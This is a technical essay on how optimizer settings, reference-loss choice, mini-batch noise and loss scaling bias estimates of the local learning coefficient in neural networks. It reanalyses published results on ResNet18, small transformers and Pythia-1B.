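In the most extensive LLC experiments on optimizer settings, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and varied one setting at a time across runs.

| Setting varied | Range | Kept fixed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
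| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

As described earlier, the estimate was lower with a higher learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum. The first two experiments gave very similar results when repeated with a momentum of 0.9. Each experiment used five random seeds per configuration and kept the sampler settings fixed. The researchers removed negative and divergent estimates by hand, and say that these were too rare to change the curves. They show the size of the effects only in plots, not as numbers.

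Their interpretation is that a noisier optimizer selects a more degenerate region. Alternatively, the region may be equally degenerate, but the checkpoint lies further above the region's minimum loss. All three changes make the optimizer noisier, so both explanations predict lower estimates. The theoretical nβ for 50,000 images is about 4,620, so an excess loss of only 0.001 nats lowers the estimate by up to 4.6.

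The training loss helps separate the two. Cross-entropy, the loss used in these runs, can't be negative, so the excess loss on the training data can't exceed the training loss. In most of the runs, the training loss fell to nearly zero. At a training loss of 0.0001, the excess could lower the estimate by no more than 0.5. The gradient noise also nearly disappears once a network fits every training example, so the weights can settle even at a high learning rate. Excess loss could matter early in these runs, but it can't explain much of a difference that remains after the training loss has fallen to nearly zero.

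That doesn't prove the LLC differs, because curvature could still be responsible. In the learning-rate experiment, each chain ran for 3,000 steps of size 0.0000002, and only the last 10% counted toward the estimate. At these settings, a direction contributes 1/4 only if its curvature is about 0.26, although the nominal threshold is about 0.0002. The estimate would fall if a higher learning rate flattened many directions whose curvature is near 0.26, for instance through weight growth.

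The edge of stability doesn't explain at least one of the three results. With learning rate ρ and momentum μ, the ceiling on sharpness in full-batch training is 2(1 + μ)/ρ. At a learning rate of 0.05, raising the momentum from 0 to 0.9 lifts this ceiling from 40 to 76, yet the estimate of the local learning coefficient fell.

The slope formula can explain the L2 regularization result, which weight growth couldn't. These runs minimized the cross-entropy plus α‖w‖², where α is the regularization strength, but the sampler used the cross-entropy alone. Training stops where the slope of the cross-entropy cancels the slope of the regularization term, which isn't a minimum of the cross-entropy. Stronger regularization leaves a larger cross-entropy slope at that point, which lowers the estimate.

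For example, if the cross-entropy is quadratic in a single weight w, with curvature 1 and a minimum at w = 1, training with α = 0.1 stops at w = 0.83, where the excess loss is 0.014. With this experiment's sampler settings, including the short chains, the slope at that point lowers the estimate by about 23. With α = 0.01, the reduction is only 0.3. This can happen in the final layer, where larger weights make the network more confident and lower the loss on examples it already gets right. Scale-invariant weight vectors don't have this effect along their length, because changing the length doesn't change the loss.

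In another experiment, Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on the MNIST handwritten digits, using either SGD or entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find regions with low free energy. Training continued until the training error was below 0.01%. Over 80 repetitions, entropy-SGD gave lower estimates, though both were around 1,000. This is good evidence that an optimizer can select regions with a lower estimate. It is less certain that those regions also have a lower LLC, because free energy at a fixed γ is also lower where the curvature is gentler.

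### A schedule in a published curve

The learning rate for Hoogland and colleagues' regression model rose until step 250,000 and then fell. The estimated local learning coefficient fell in stages LR3 and LR4, mostly while the learning rate was rising, and rose slightly in LR5, while the learning rate was falling. You would expect this pattern if excess loss were responsible.

Excess loss is too small to explain the fall of 44.1 in LR4, though. With nβ = 66.7, that fall would require the excess loss to rise by 0.66. Decay should later have removed most of this increase, lowering the test loss by a similar amount. But the test loss fell by only 0.029 from the start of LR5 to the end of training, even though the learning rate was still at 72% of its peak when LR5 began. If decay removed nearly all the remaining excess, then excess loss lowered the estimate by no more than about 2 at the start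 of LR5 and about 3 at the peak rate. That could explain the small rise in LR5, which is within the noise anyway.

The simple argument from the ceiling on sharpness doesn't explain the fall either, because the measured curvature began to rise around step 120,000, when the learning rate was less than halfway to its peak. This doesn't rule out an effect of the learning rate on curvature, since the model was trained with Adam.

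No learning-rate schedule can explain the language model's curve, but the model's excess loss could still have changed. To produce the dip of 1.57 in LM3, the excess loss would have to rise by about 0.07 nats. Hoogland and colleagues observe that this dip, like the one in their one-layer model, came before a noticeable bump in the loss. A brief instability could produce both the dip and the bump, but nobody seems to have checked.

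No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare LLC estimates across learning-rate schedules or follow them through a decay phase. The nearest is probably *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025), which studies how degeneracy affects the movement of the weights under SGD. It estimates the LLC frequently during training on MNIST and tries different optimizer settings. *Almost Bayesian* argues that SGD ends up with something like the Bayesian distribution over weights, adjusted for which regions SGD can reach. If so, this supports the idea that optimizer settings select different regions, but we still wouldn't know how much of a rise during decay comes from settling.

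### Branch and decay

The most direct test is to let each checkpoint settle before estimating its LLC. This means copying the weights and the optimizer's internal state, training the copy while the learning rate falls to nearly zero, and then estimating the LLC on the copy. The main run continues unchanged, and the new estimates form a second curve in which every checkpoint is close to its valley floor.

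If a rise in the original curve disappears from the second curve, settling probably caused it. If the rise remains at full size, excess loss wasn't the main cause.

The branch must be long enough for the steep directions to settle, but short compared with the time the model takes to progress downstream. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) derives the same condition for the decay phase of a normal schedule. In the toy model of *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, the best schedule for a direction with curvature h takes at most 2/(h·ρ_min) steps to reach a final rate of ρ_min, regardless of the earlier rate. For a curvature of 10 and a final rate of 0.0001, the limit is 2,000 steps.

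A branch with decay also adds some ordinary training, so you need a second branch of the same length at an unchanged rate. The difference between their estimates is the effect of decay. Trying two branch lengths can also help identify the cause of a rise. If the estimate levels off once the loss has settled, excess loss is the likely cause, whereas a slow further rise suggests sharpening or real learning.

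Training the branches takes little compute for small models. Hoogland and colleagues used about 6 GPU hours to train the language model and around 200 to estimate its LLC at all the checkpoints. Fifty branches of 500 steps would add up to half of one training run, or about 3 GPU hours, and the control branches would double that.

Decay can also change what the network learns. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that adding warmup and decay to whole training runs could bring networks closer to the solutions predicted for a Bayesian learner, which sometimes memorizes instead of generalizing. The effect was fragile. In one setting, it appeared with 500 warmup steps but not with 5,000. These were full runs, not short branches, but they are a reason to measure the mechanism at the end of each branch too. For an induction circuit, this would mean checking that the attention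 patterns are the same before and after the decay.

### Cheaper checks

You can average the weights of several nearby checkpoints instead of training further. If their positions across the valley are independent, averaging K checkpoints divides the excess loss by K. The checkpoints need to be several times 1/(ρh) steps apart, or they will all be on the same side of the valley. The valley must also be fairly straight, or the average can have a higher loss than the checkpoints. In the two-weight example, (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) both have zero loss, but their average, (2, 2/3), has a loss of 0.056. At the language model's nβ, that extra loss would lower the estimate by up to 1.2.

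One can also train the same network with decay starting at different times and compare the runs at matched loss. If the rise shifts with the start of decay, it depends on the schedule. Matching the loss isn't enough, because one run's loss of 3.00 can be a floor of 2.95 plus an excess of 0.05, while another's is a floor of 3.00 with no excess. The two runs may also make their errors on different data.

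You can measure the excess loss by changing the temperature. If you halve nβ and γ and double the sampler's step size, the curvature threshold and the step-size error stay the same. For a quadratic loss, the soft count then doesn't change, but the amount the slopes subtract from the estimate is halved. If the language model's estimate rises by 0.54 when nβ goes from 21.7 to 10.85, the excess loss affecting the estimate was about 0.05. The samples spread about 40% further at the lower nβ, so this measurement requires the quadratic approximation to hold over that distance.

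At a minimum, researchers should report the gradient norm beside each estimate, measured on a large sample because noise dominates the gradient of a single mini-batch. Readers can then use the upper bound given earlier to calculate the most that the slopes could have lowered the estimate. For the slopes to explain the fall of 44.1 in LR4, for instance, the regression model's gradient norm would have to be at least 0.36 by the end of the stage.

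You can also change the loss so that every checkpoint is at a minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the volume of nearby weights whose outputs stay close to the trained network's, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so the checkpoint has no slope and no excess loss. An LLC estimated with this loss would count the directions in weight space that change the current outputs, including the network's mistakes. That isn't the usual LLC, but if the usual LLC rises during decay and this one doesn't, the rise probably came from slopes, excess loss or negative curvature.

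## How much of a trend comes from the reference loss and mini-batch noise?

In the two networks that Hoogland and colleagues trained, the fall in the reference loss accounts for nearly all of the rise in the estimate during LR2 and LM4, the stages where in-context learning appeared. The estimate is nβ times the gap between the mean sampled loss and the reference loss, which is the loss at the checkpoint, so it rises if training lowers the reference loss but not the mean sampled loss. Mini-batch noise seems to have little effect on their estimates, but it can reverse the trend of another estimator, which needs no reference loss.

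### Splitting each change in two

Rearranging the definition of the estimate gives

mean sampled loss = loss at the checkpoint + estimate / (nβ)

You can therefore recover changes in the mean sampled loss from any curve published with the loss and nβ. In stage LR2, for instance, the regression model's estimate rose by 149. Dividing by nβ = 66.7 gives 2.23, and the test loss fell by 2.21, so the mean sampled loss changed by only about 0.02.

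The next table splits the change in the estimate into two parts for each of the ten stages. The third column is nβ times the fall in test loss, and the fourth is the rest of the change.

| Stage | Change in estimate | From the reference loss | From the mean sampled loss | Change in mean sampled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | +26.4 | +50.6 | −24.2 | −1.11 |
| LM2 | +22.5 | +26.5 | −4.0 | −0.18 |
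| LM3 | −1.57 | +3.9 | −5.5 | −0.25 |
| LM4 | +8.62 | +8.7 | −0.1 | 0.00 |
| LM5 | +1.77 | +7.4 | −5.6 | −0.26 |
| LR1 | +21.4 | +21.3 | +0.1 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | +149 | +147.4 | +1.6 | +0.02 |
| LR3 | −12.3 | +4.7 | −17.0 | −0.25 |
| LR4 | −44.1 | +3.3 | −47.4 | −0.71 |
| LR5 | +3.56 | +1.9 | +1.6 | +0.02 |

Only the second column comes from Hoogland and colleagues. The others are calculated from their rounded figures, assuming that the test loss changed by as much as the loss on the sampler's own data. The regression model's repeated estimates had a standard deviation of 4.2, which corresponds to 0.06 in the mean sampled loss, so the changes in LR1 and LR2 could well be zero.

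In LR2 the checkpoint improved by 2.21, but the sampled networks didn't improve. If the loss landscape around the checkpoint had only moved down without changing shape, the sampled networks would have improved as much as the checkpoint, and the estimate wouldn't have changed.

The likely reason is that the sampler's noise destroys what the network has just learned. A regression model that ignores the examples and always predicts zero has an expected loss of about 4.1, and the network's loss was close to this at the end of LR1. Unless the estimate was negative at that point, the mean sampled loss was at least about 4.1, and it was still that high at the end of LR2, when the checkpoint's own loss had fallen to about 2. The sampled networks therefore did no better on average than a model that always predicts zero.

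The sampler's settings make this plausible. With γ = 13.3, the sampled values of a weight that the loss doesn't constrain have a standard deviation of 0.27 around its trained value. That is larger than the weights in a layer with 64 inputs commonly are at the start of training, which is around 0.1.

### A fragile gain in loss

The estimate did respond to a real change in LR2, when in-context learning appeared. Hoogland and colleagues measured in-context learning separately, by comparing the model's loss late and early in a sequence. A new mechanism that stops working when the weights move a little should also raise the estimate, because the network now depends on those weights.

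But the estimate would have risen by the same amount for any other improvement of 2.21 in the loss that the noise destroyed. The same is true of LM4, the stage when the induction heads formed. The test loss fell by 0.40, the loss of the sampled networks didn't fall, and the estimate rose by 21.7 times 0.40. If the model had instead memorized some common phrases that lowered the loss by as much and were as easily disrupted by the noise, the curve would look identical. In both stages, the curve of estimates is the loss curve turned upside down and multiplied by nβ, so it adds little information about the mechanism beyond what is already in the loss curve.

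The other stages of the language model show that the estimate doesn't always mirror the loss. In LM1, when the model learned which tokens tend to follow which, the sampled networks improved almost half as much as the checkpoint. In LM2 they improved about 15% as much. In LM3 they improved more than the checkpoint, which is why the estimate dipped although the loss fell.

In LR3 and LR4, the reference loss and the estimate fell together. A lower reference loss raises the estimate if the mean sampled loss stays the same, so the drop of 0.12 over the two stages would have added about 8 on its own. The estimate fell by 56 instead because the mean sampled loss dropped by 0.96. The network had become much more robust to changes in its weights, which could be due to the collapse of the normalization weights or to gentler curvature.

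Grokking is another case where the reference loss explains little. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the training loss collapsed early in the run, but the estimate peaked later and then fell, and its curve closely resembled the validation loss curve. With nβ at 30, a remaining training loss of 0.01 could move the estimate by at most 0.3. If the training loss was already that low, the peak must come from the sampled networks.

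You can check a rise for mirroring by plotting the mean sampled loss and the checkpoint's loss separately. If the mean sampled loss is flat, you can save some of the sampled networks and measure the mechanism in them, for example with the in-context learning score. If the mechanism is gone, the sampler is moving too far to describe the region where the mechanism works, and you need a stronger γ or a larger nβ.

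### The same pattern in a larger model

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* applies the same identity to Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints. The task is to predict the correct closing bracket in strings with two or four types of bracket. In both versions, the estimate for the whole model had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss.

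The paper then tests how well a single constant for the mean sampled loss reproduces the curve. The constant explains 86% of the variance with two bracket types and 92% with four. The fitted constants are 9.0 and 9.8 nats, not far below the 10.8 nats of a model that gives all 50,304 tokens the same probability. This agrees with a direct measurement at the final checkpoint, where the sampled networks averaged 10.56 nats and the model's own loss was 1.38.

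Most of the agreement comes from early training. From step 2,000 on, the constant explains only 18% and 49% of the variance. Estimates for individual attention heads and layers also reflect more than the loss. The paper compares them with a probe, a linear readout of how well the model represents the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. The typical correlation was still 0.61 after controls for the loss and checkpoint order, and 0.46 after a further control for weight size. These correlations are between levels, however, and changes in the estimate and in the probe between neighbouring checkpoints were practically unrelated.

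The mean sampled loss can also fall below the reference. In a repeat of the sampling with γ at 100 and nβ at 636, the chains trained the model on the small set of strings they were using, and the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases. At the smaller of two step sizes, the median was −172, which corresponds to a sampled loss about 0.27 nats below the checkpoint's.

### Three reference losses, three trends

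The checkpoint's loss is the right one to subtract at a local minimum, but there is no agreed choice elsewhere. Cai tested how much the choice matters by training five small networks from different random starts to classify MNIST digits for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The networks were trained using SGD with a constant learning rate of 0.01, a batch size of 64, and no momentum or weight decay. Cai ran five sampling chains at every checkpoint with an inverse temperature of 10,000. The localization radius, 1/√γ, equaled the root-mean-square size of the network's weights, so the penalty weakened as the weights grew.

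From the same chains, Cai calculated the estimate with three reference losses:

- the loss at the checkpoint, which is the usual choice
- the lowest loss that the chain measured on its path
- the lowest loss on the path at epoch 100, used for all the checkpoints

The table gives the averages over the five networks. The last two columns belong to the variance-based estimator.

| Epoch | Training loss | Checkpoint reference | Path minimum | Final reference | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
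|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |
| Change, 40 to 100 | −0.053 | +120.7 | −25.9 | −411.9 | −242.2 | +48.3 |

In all five networks, the estimate rose between epochs 40 and 100 when the reference was the checkpoint's loss and fell when it was either of the other two. Anyone who reads a rise as new structure and a fall as simplification would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same chains, depending on the reference.

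The identity explains why the first and third trends differ. With a fixed reference, the trend is nβ times the change in the mean sampled loss, which fell by 0.041. The training loss fell by 0.053 over the same period, so with the checkpoint's loss as the reference, the estimate rose by 10,000 times the difference of 0.012, or about 120.

Using a fixed final reference instead counts all later training progress as part of the earlier estimates, so the curve will fall in almost any successful run. Using the path minimum makes the estimate depend on where the chain happened to go. At epoch 40, the lowest loss on the path was about 0.083, higher than the checkpoint's 0.070, so the chain had not reached a minimum. The lowest of many noisy measurements is also too low on average. Cai used this reference on a toy loss with a true coefficient near 0.5 and got an estimate of about 11.

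The checkpoint reference fails most clearly early in training. Before any training, the estimate was −15,513. Given the untrained networks' loss of 2.30, this implies a mean sampled loss of only 0.75, so the sampler itself had largely trained the networks.

### An estimator with no reference loss

There is a way to avoid choosing a reference. Write t for nβ, as before. Near a minimum with loss L*, the mean sampled loss is approximately L* + λ/t. If you sample at two temperatures, t₁ and t₂, and subtract one mean from the other, L* cancels:

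λ ≈ (mean₁ − mean₂) / (1/t₁ − 1/t₂)

This is a method of Watanabe's. Takio and Suzuki show how a later method, by Toru Imai, follows from it when the two temperatures approach each other. You then need only the rate at which the mean sampled loss changes with t, and this rate is minus the variance of the sampled loss at a single temperature. Since λ/t changes at a rate of −λ/t², the estimate is

λ̂ = (nβ)² × variance of the sampled loss

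For a single weight w with loss a·w², the samples have variance 1/(2ta), so the sampled loss has variance 1/(2t²). Multiplying by t² gives 1/2, whatever a is. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, so this estimate doesn't need a reference loss.

However, the variance is harder to measure than the mean. Takio and Suzuki found Imai's estimates highly variable in preliminary experiments. Their own estimator again subtracts a reference, but the reference is the loss of the samples' averaged predictions instead of the loss at one point. They report less bias and less variance than with either older method on a normal distribution and a mixture of two Poisson distributions, but they didn't test their estimator on neural networks.

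The variance-based estimate also still depends on the sampler's settings. A direction at the curvature threshold adds 1/8 to it, compared with 1/4 to the usual estimate. Slopes still bias the result too. Cai shows that a straight slope raises the variance-based estimate by exactly as much as it lowers the usual one.

### Subtracting the noise

In practice, you measure the loss of a sampled network on a random batch of data, so the measured losses vary even if the networks are all equally good. In the mean this noise averages out, but in the variance it adds up. Cai's correction estimates the noise by measuring each network many times:

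1. At each point on the path, measure the loss on 512 separate batches of 64 images and average the results.
2. Calculate the variance of these averages along the path and multiply it by (nβ)². This is the uncorrected estimate.
3. At each point, calculate the variance among the 512 separate losses and divide it by 512. This is the noise variance of that point's average.
4. Average the noise variances over the path, multiply by (nβ)², and subtract the result from the uncorrected estimate.

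Cai proves that the result is correct on average for any given path. The proof requires new batches, independent of the ones used to move the sampler. Hoogland and colleagues reuse the mini-batch losses from the sampler's own steps, which would not meet this requirement, and there is only one such loss per step.

Noise made up 55.1% of the uncorrected value at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59.2% at epoch 100. At epoch 40, the noise in each average had a standard deviation of only 0.0025 nats, but the real differences between the sampled networks were smaller, at about 0.0013 nats. The factor (nβ)² multiplies both variances by 100 million.

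Subtracting the mini-batch noise term reverses the trend between epochs 40 and 100. The uncorrected estimate fell by 242.2 over that period, but the noise term fell by 290.5, so the corrected estimate rose by 48.3. It rose in all five networks. The corrected curves fell by 86% to 88% from epoch 1 to a minimum between epochs 37 and 49, then rose by 28% to 39%. The uncorrected curve has no such rise, because the network's losses on different images became more alike during training, which lowered the noise.

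For a dataset this small, it is simpler to measure the loss on the whole training set. The 512 batches contain 32,768 images and the training set has 60,000, so a full evaluation would take less than twice the computation and leave no mini-batch noise to subtract. The correction is more useful for language models, where a full evaluation at every step is infeasible. Full evaluations at a few of the MNIST checkpoints would still be a good test of the correction.

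### What the corrected rise could mean

The late rise is hard to interpret because no one has identified a mechanism that forms in these networks after epoch 40. The study is also an unrefereed preprint about one small network on one easy task.

The result depends on localization as well. Cai repeated the measurement with half, twice and four times the original radius.

| Radius, relative to the original | Corrected estimate at epoch 40 | Uncorrected change, 40 to 100 | Corrected change, 40 to 100 |
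|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.5 | −345.9 | +5.5 |
| 1 | 179.8 | −242.2 | +48.3 |
| 2 | 463.1 | −8.3 | +101.1 |
| 4 | 840.3 | +76.1 | +53.4 |

The corrected estimate rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius, so the direction of the change is fairly robust, but its size is not. At the largest radius, the correction no longer reverses the average trend.

A more serious problem is that the rise disappears in most networks when the linear slope is removed. For every sampled network, Cai calculated how much the loss would have changed if the landscape were a plane with the checkpoint's gradient, and subtracted this amount. At the original radius, the corrected estimate fell by 64.8 on average and rose in only two of the five networks. At the other three radii, it rose in zero, one and zero networks.

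The rise of 48.3 is the sum of three parts: −64.8 from the remainder after subtracting the slope, −166.6 from the slope alone, and +279.7 from the covariance between them. The whole rise therefore comes from how the slope and the rest of the landscape vary together along the path. Cai warns that the remainder is very sensitive to the radius and doesn't measure curvature, so the test doesn't show that the curvature fell. But you can't attribute the rise to curvature or to the LLC either.

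### Noise that moves the sampler

Mini-batches also affect where the sampler goes, because its gradients are computed from them. Correcting the measured losses can't undo this. A sampler with exact gradients and small steps settles into a balance in which it makes every move as often as the reverse move. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) measures how far SGLD departs from this balance and proposes this measure as a diagnostic of sampling bias. The departure shrinks as the batches get larger and becomes negligible when they are large enough.

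You can calculate the size of the effect in one direction. If s² is the variance of a single example's gradient along it and m is the batch size, each step gets extra noise. Relative to the noise that SGLD adds on purpose, the extra variance is

η·(nβ)²·s² / (4m)

With s² = 1, this is 0.12% for the language model and 0.03% for the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues varied the batch size at eight checkpoints of the regression model and found a negligible effect on the estimates, which is consistent with these small values. Reusing the sampler's batches to measure the loss, instead of drawing new ones, also made no real difference.

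Mini-batch noise affects Cai's sampler much more because nβ is so large. Even with 1,024 images per batch, the extra noise is 24% when s² = 1. For small steps, that raises a quadratic direction's contribution to the mean-based estimate by 24% and to the variance-based one by about 55%. As the network fits more of its training images, s² should shrink, and so would both contributions. Part of a falling trend could therefore come from mini-batch noise in the sampler's gradients. Doubling the batch size at two checkpoints would show how large this part is.

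### Reusing random seeds

Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed before each estimate, so the sampler gets the same sequence of batches and the same Gaussian noise at every checkpoint. With different seeds, the curve of estimates had the same overall shape but more jitter, which was barely noticeable except late in training.

Shared seeds help because neighbouring checkpoints then tend to have similar random errors, which partly cancel when you compare them. If each estimate has a standard deviation of σ and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the difference between two estimates has a variance of

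2σ²·(1 − ρ)

With σ = 4.2 and independent seeds, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 5.9. If shared seeds raise the correlation between them to 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 1.9.

The error that the checkpoints share remains, though. If one sequence of random numbers makes every estimate 4% too high, a true rise from 20 to 170 appears as a rise from 20.8 to 176.8. The curve overstates the rise by 6, and you can't tell from its shape because the error grows as smoothly as the estimate does.

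Shared seeds also don't reduce bias, the error that remains after averaging over all possible seeds. A falling reference loss raises the estimate whichever seed is used, and long steps and noisy gradients also shift the average estimate. A smooth curve can therefore be wrong in the same way at every checkpoint, or increasingly wrong as training changes the loss landscape.

It is best to calculate the whole curve several times, using the same seed at every checkpoint within a curve and a new seed for each curve. The spread across curves in the rise between two checkpoints then gives the random error in that rise. Cai used different random numbers at each checkpoint but reused them across radii, which makes the comparison between radii more precise and leaves the jitter between checkpoints visible.

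## What happens when the loss changes scale or other data come to dominate it?

Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the LLC, but it changes the estimate in exactly the same way as multiplying the inverse temperature nβ by that constant. The loss can also change scale on only part of the data. When a classifier becomes very confident about common examples, the loss on them flattens, and rarer examples account for more of the estimate.

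### A constant factor in the loss

Suppose you replace the loss L with c·L, where c is a positive constant. The estimate becomes

nβ · [mean of c·L − c·L(w₀)] = (c·nβ) · [mean of L − L(w₀)]

The loss also appears only as a product with nβ in the localized distribution and in the SGLD step, so multiplying the loss by c has the same effect there as multiplying nβ by c. If you divide nβ by c to compensate, and use the same random numbers and mini-batches, the chain takes the same steps as before and returns the same estimate, whatever the shape of the loss.

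Multiplying the loss by a constant factor doesn't change the LLC, because the factor, like the steepness of a quadratic loss, changes only the constant in V(ε) and not the exponent.

Multiplying the loss by c divides the estimate's curvature threshold by c. Doubling the loss therefore raises the contribution of a direction at the threshold from 0.25 to 0.33. When localization is weak, it also doubles the amount by which excess loss lowers the estimate.

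Ordinary choices introduce such factors. The table shows how some of these choices affect the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, which has a threshold of 4.6. The thresholds in the last column refer to the curvature of the original loss.

| Change | Same effect as multiplying nβ by | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sum the loss over 1,023 tokens instead of averaging | 1,023 | 0.0045 |
| Measure the loss in bits instead of nats | 1.44 | 3.2 |
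| Halve the loss | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| Set nβ from a batch size of 200 instead of 100 | 1.74 | 2.6 |

The first row makes by far the largest difference. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) use texts of 1,024 tokens and average the loss over the 1,023 predictions in each. They point out that if you treat a whole text as one example, the averaging divides the effective inverse temperature by 1,023. Their nβ of 30 therefore gives the data the weight of 30 tokens, or about 3% of one text. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* instead writes the loss as a sum over positions, so a value of nβ is hard to interpret without knowing which convention the code follows.

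The last row comes from the batch-size rule, nβ = m/log m, which gives 21.7 for a batch of 100 and 37.7 for a batch of 200. Under this rule, doubling the batch size to reduce noise also lowers the threshold. Baker and colleagues kept nβ at 30 for batch sizes of both 64 and 16, although the rule would give 15.4 and 5.8. A fixed nβ makes the two sets of samples easier to compare.

For regression, the scale of the loss depends on the assumed noise and the units. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, turn squared error into a likelihood by taking the exponential of its negative, which implies a noise variance of 1/2. Assuming a variance of 1/8 instead would multiply the loss by four. Recording positions in millimetres instead of metres, with the variance still set to 1/2, would multiply it by a million.

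A factor that changes during training can create a trend, whereas a constant factor can only change a trend's size. For example, some language models train on longer texts towards the end of training. If the loss is a sum over tokens, doubling the length roughly doubles the loss. If it is an average, the scale stays about the same, but each early position counts half as much, and the added later positions, which are usually easier to predict, get the other half of the weight.

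### Extra terms in the loss

Training code often adds terms to the main loss, such as a penalty on large weights. If the sampler uses the total loss, the estimate includes the curvature of these terms. Adding 0.001·‖w‖² to the loss gives every direction an extra curvature of 0.002. At the language model's sampler settings, this adds only about 0.0002 to the estimate for each direction that was flat before. But if nearly all of the 3 million directions were flat, these additions would sum to about 650, or 11 times the estimate's rise over the whole training run.

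In this case the LLC rises too, because the loss is now quadratic in directions where it was flat. The increase is not evidence about what the network computes, and changing the penalty's strength halfway through training would make the curve jump. Leaving such terms out of the sampled loss is safer, but the checkpoint may then not be a minimum of the remaining loss, as the L2 experiment in ResNet18 showed, so the slope needs checking.

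### Growing confidence

In classification, the network itself can change the scale of the loss. With two classes, let the margin be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The network gives the correct class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), and the loss is −log p. If you differentiate this twice with respect to the margin, you get

p·(1 − p)

Each example's curvature is multiplied by this weight, which is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.0066 at a margin of 5. An example with a margin of 5 therefore contributes about one-sixteenth as much curvature as one with a margin of 2, although the network predicts the same class for both.

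If a weight raises the margin of half the examples and lowers the margin of the other half by the same amount, the two slopes cancel. The loss then has a minimum with respect to this weight, and the LLC is 1/2. If the margins grow from 2 to 5 for some other reason, the curvature falls from 0.105 to 0.0066. With a threshold of 0.01, the estimate falls from 0.46 to 0.20, even though the predicted classes and the LLC don't change.

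Curvature also depends on how strongly a weight affects the margin, so larger scores don't always lower it. Suppose the final layer's weights grow and multiply all the scores by a factor s. A weight in an earlier layer then affects the margin s times as strongly, which contributes a factor of s² to its curvature. At small margins this outweighs the fall in p·(1 − p), so for a single example the curvature with respect to earlier weights rises until the margin reaches about 2.4, then falls. The curvature with respect to the final layer's own weights only falls, because their effect on the margin doesn't grow.

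Confidence matters most when the labels are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters classifies every training example correctly. The network can then always lower its loss by making all the scores larger, so the margins can keep growing long after the predictions have settled. The training loss limits how much curvature can remain, because p·(1 − p) is never larger than −log p, so the average weight p·(1 − p) can't exceed the average loss.

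This is another possible reason for the lower estimates that Lau and colleagues found in ResNet18 at higher learning rates. The training loss was nearly zero in most of those runs, but a run that ends at a loss of 0.0001 can have a tenth of the curvature of one that ends at 0.001, even though both look like zero on an ordinary plot. If the higher learning rates led to a lower final loss, that alone could explain the lower estimates.

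Text is different because the next token usually stays uncertain. If a word follows a phrase 70% of the time, the loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where the weight is 0.21. However, some tokens are almost certain, such as the rest of a name that has already appeared, and an induction circuit helps predict these. As the model becomes confident about them, their contribution to the curvature could fade even though the circuit still works.

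Label smoothing makes classification more like text in this respect. It replaces the certain label with a slightly uncertain one, such as 95% for the correct class and 5% for the other. Training then settles at p = 0.95, where the weight is 0.048. Because p no longer approaches 1, a network trained with label smoothing can have a higher estimate than one that predicts the same classes without it, even though smoothing doesn't rescale the loss by a constant or change the weight at a given p.

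The second derivative of squared error with respect to the output is always 2, so squared error has no such weighting. Growing confidence therefore can't explain the falls in the regression model.

### Two groups of data

Confidence rarely grows evenly across the data. Suppose 90% of the examples belong to a common group and 10% to a rare one, and the network has one parameter for each group. If each parameter changes its group's margins one for one, the loss's curvature in that parameter is the group's frequency times p·(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. Each parameter contributes 1/2 to the LLC, for a total of 1.

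With a threshold of 0.01 and p = 0.5 in both groups, the curvature is 0.225 for the common group and 0.025 for the rare group. The common group contributes 0.48 to the estimate and the rare group contributes 0.36, which is 43% of the 0.84 total.

Now the network learns the common group, and p rises to 0.99 there. The curvature for that group falls to 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0089, and its contribution to the estimate falls to 0.24. The rare group's contribution hasn't changed, so the total is now 0.59. The rare group's share has risen to 60%, although it makes up only a tenth of the data.

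These figures cover only the curvature part of the estimate, not the slope term. The slope is zero if each parameter raises half of its group's margins and lowers the other half. If the parameter raises all of them, learning the common group also removes a large slope. The average loss falls by about 0.61 nats, which at nβ = 21.7 could raise the estimate by up to 13 and hide the fall of 0.24. Confidence should therefore show up mainly in directions that don't change the overall size of the scores, or late in training, when little loss remains.

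### Patterns too weak to count

Whether a pattern affects the estimate depends on both its frequency and the threshold. If a pattern occurs in one token out of a thousand, its direction contributes 1/4 only if the curvature it produces when it occurs is a thousand times the threshold. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* develops a more general version of this idea for text.

It starts from a table of how likely each continuation is after each context. A singular value decomposition splits the table into separate patterns, or modes, each with a strength. In the simplest case, one token is always followed by a particular second token, which appears nowhere else. The strength of this mode is the square root of the pair's probability, so a pair that makes up one in 10,000 token pairs has a strength of 0.01. Real text gives broader modes. One of the strongest in the Pile links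 contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to".

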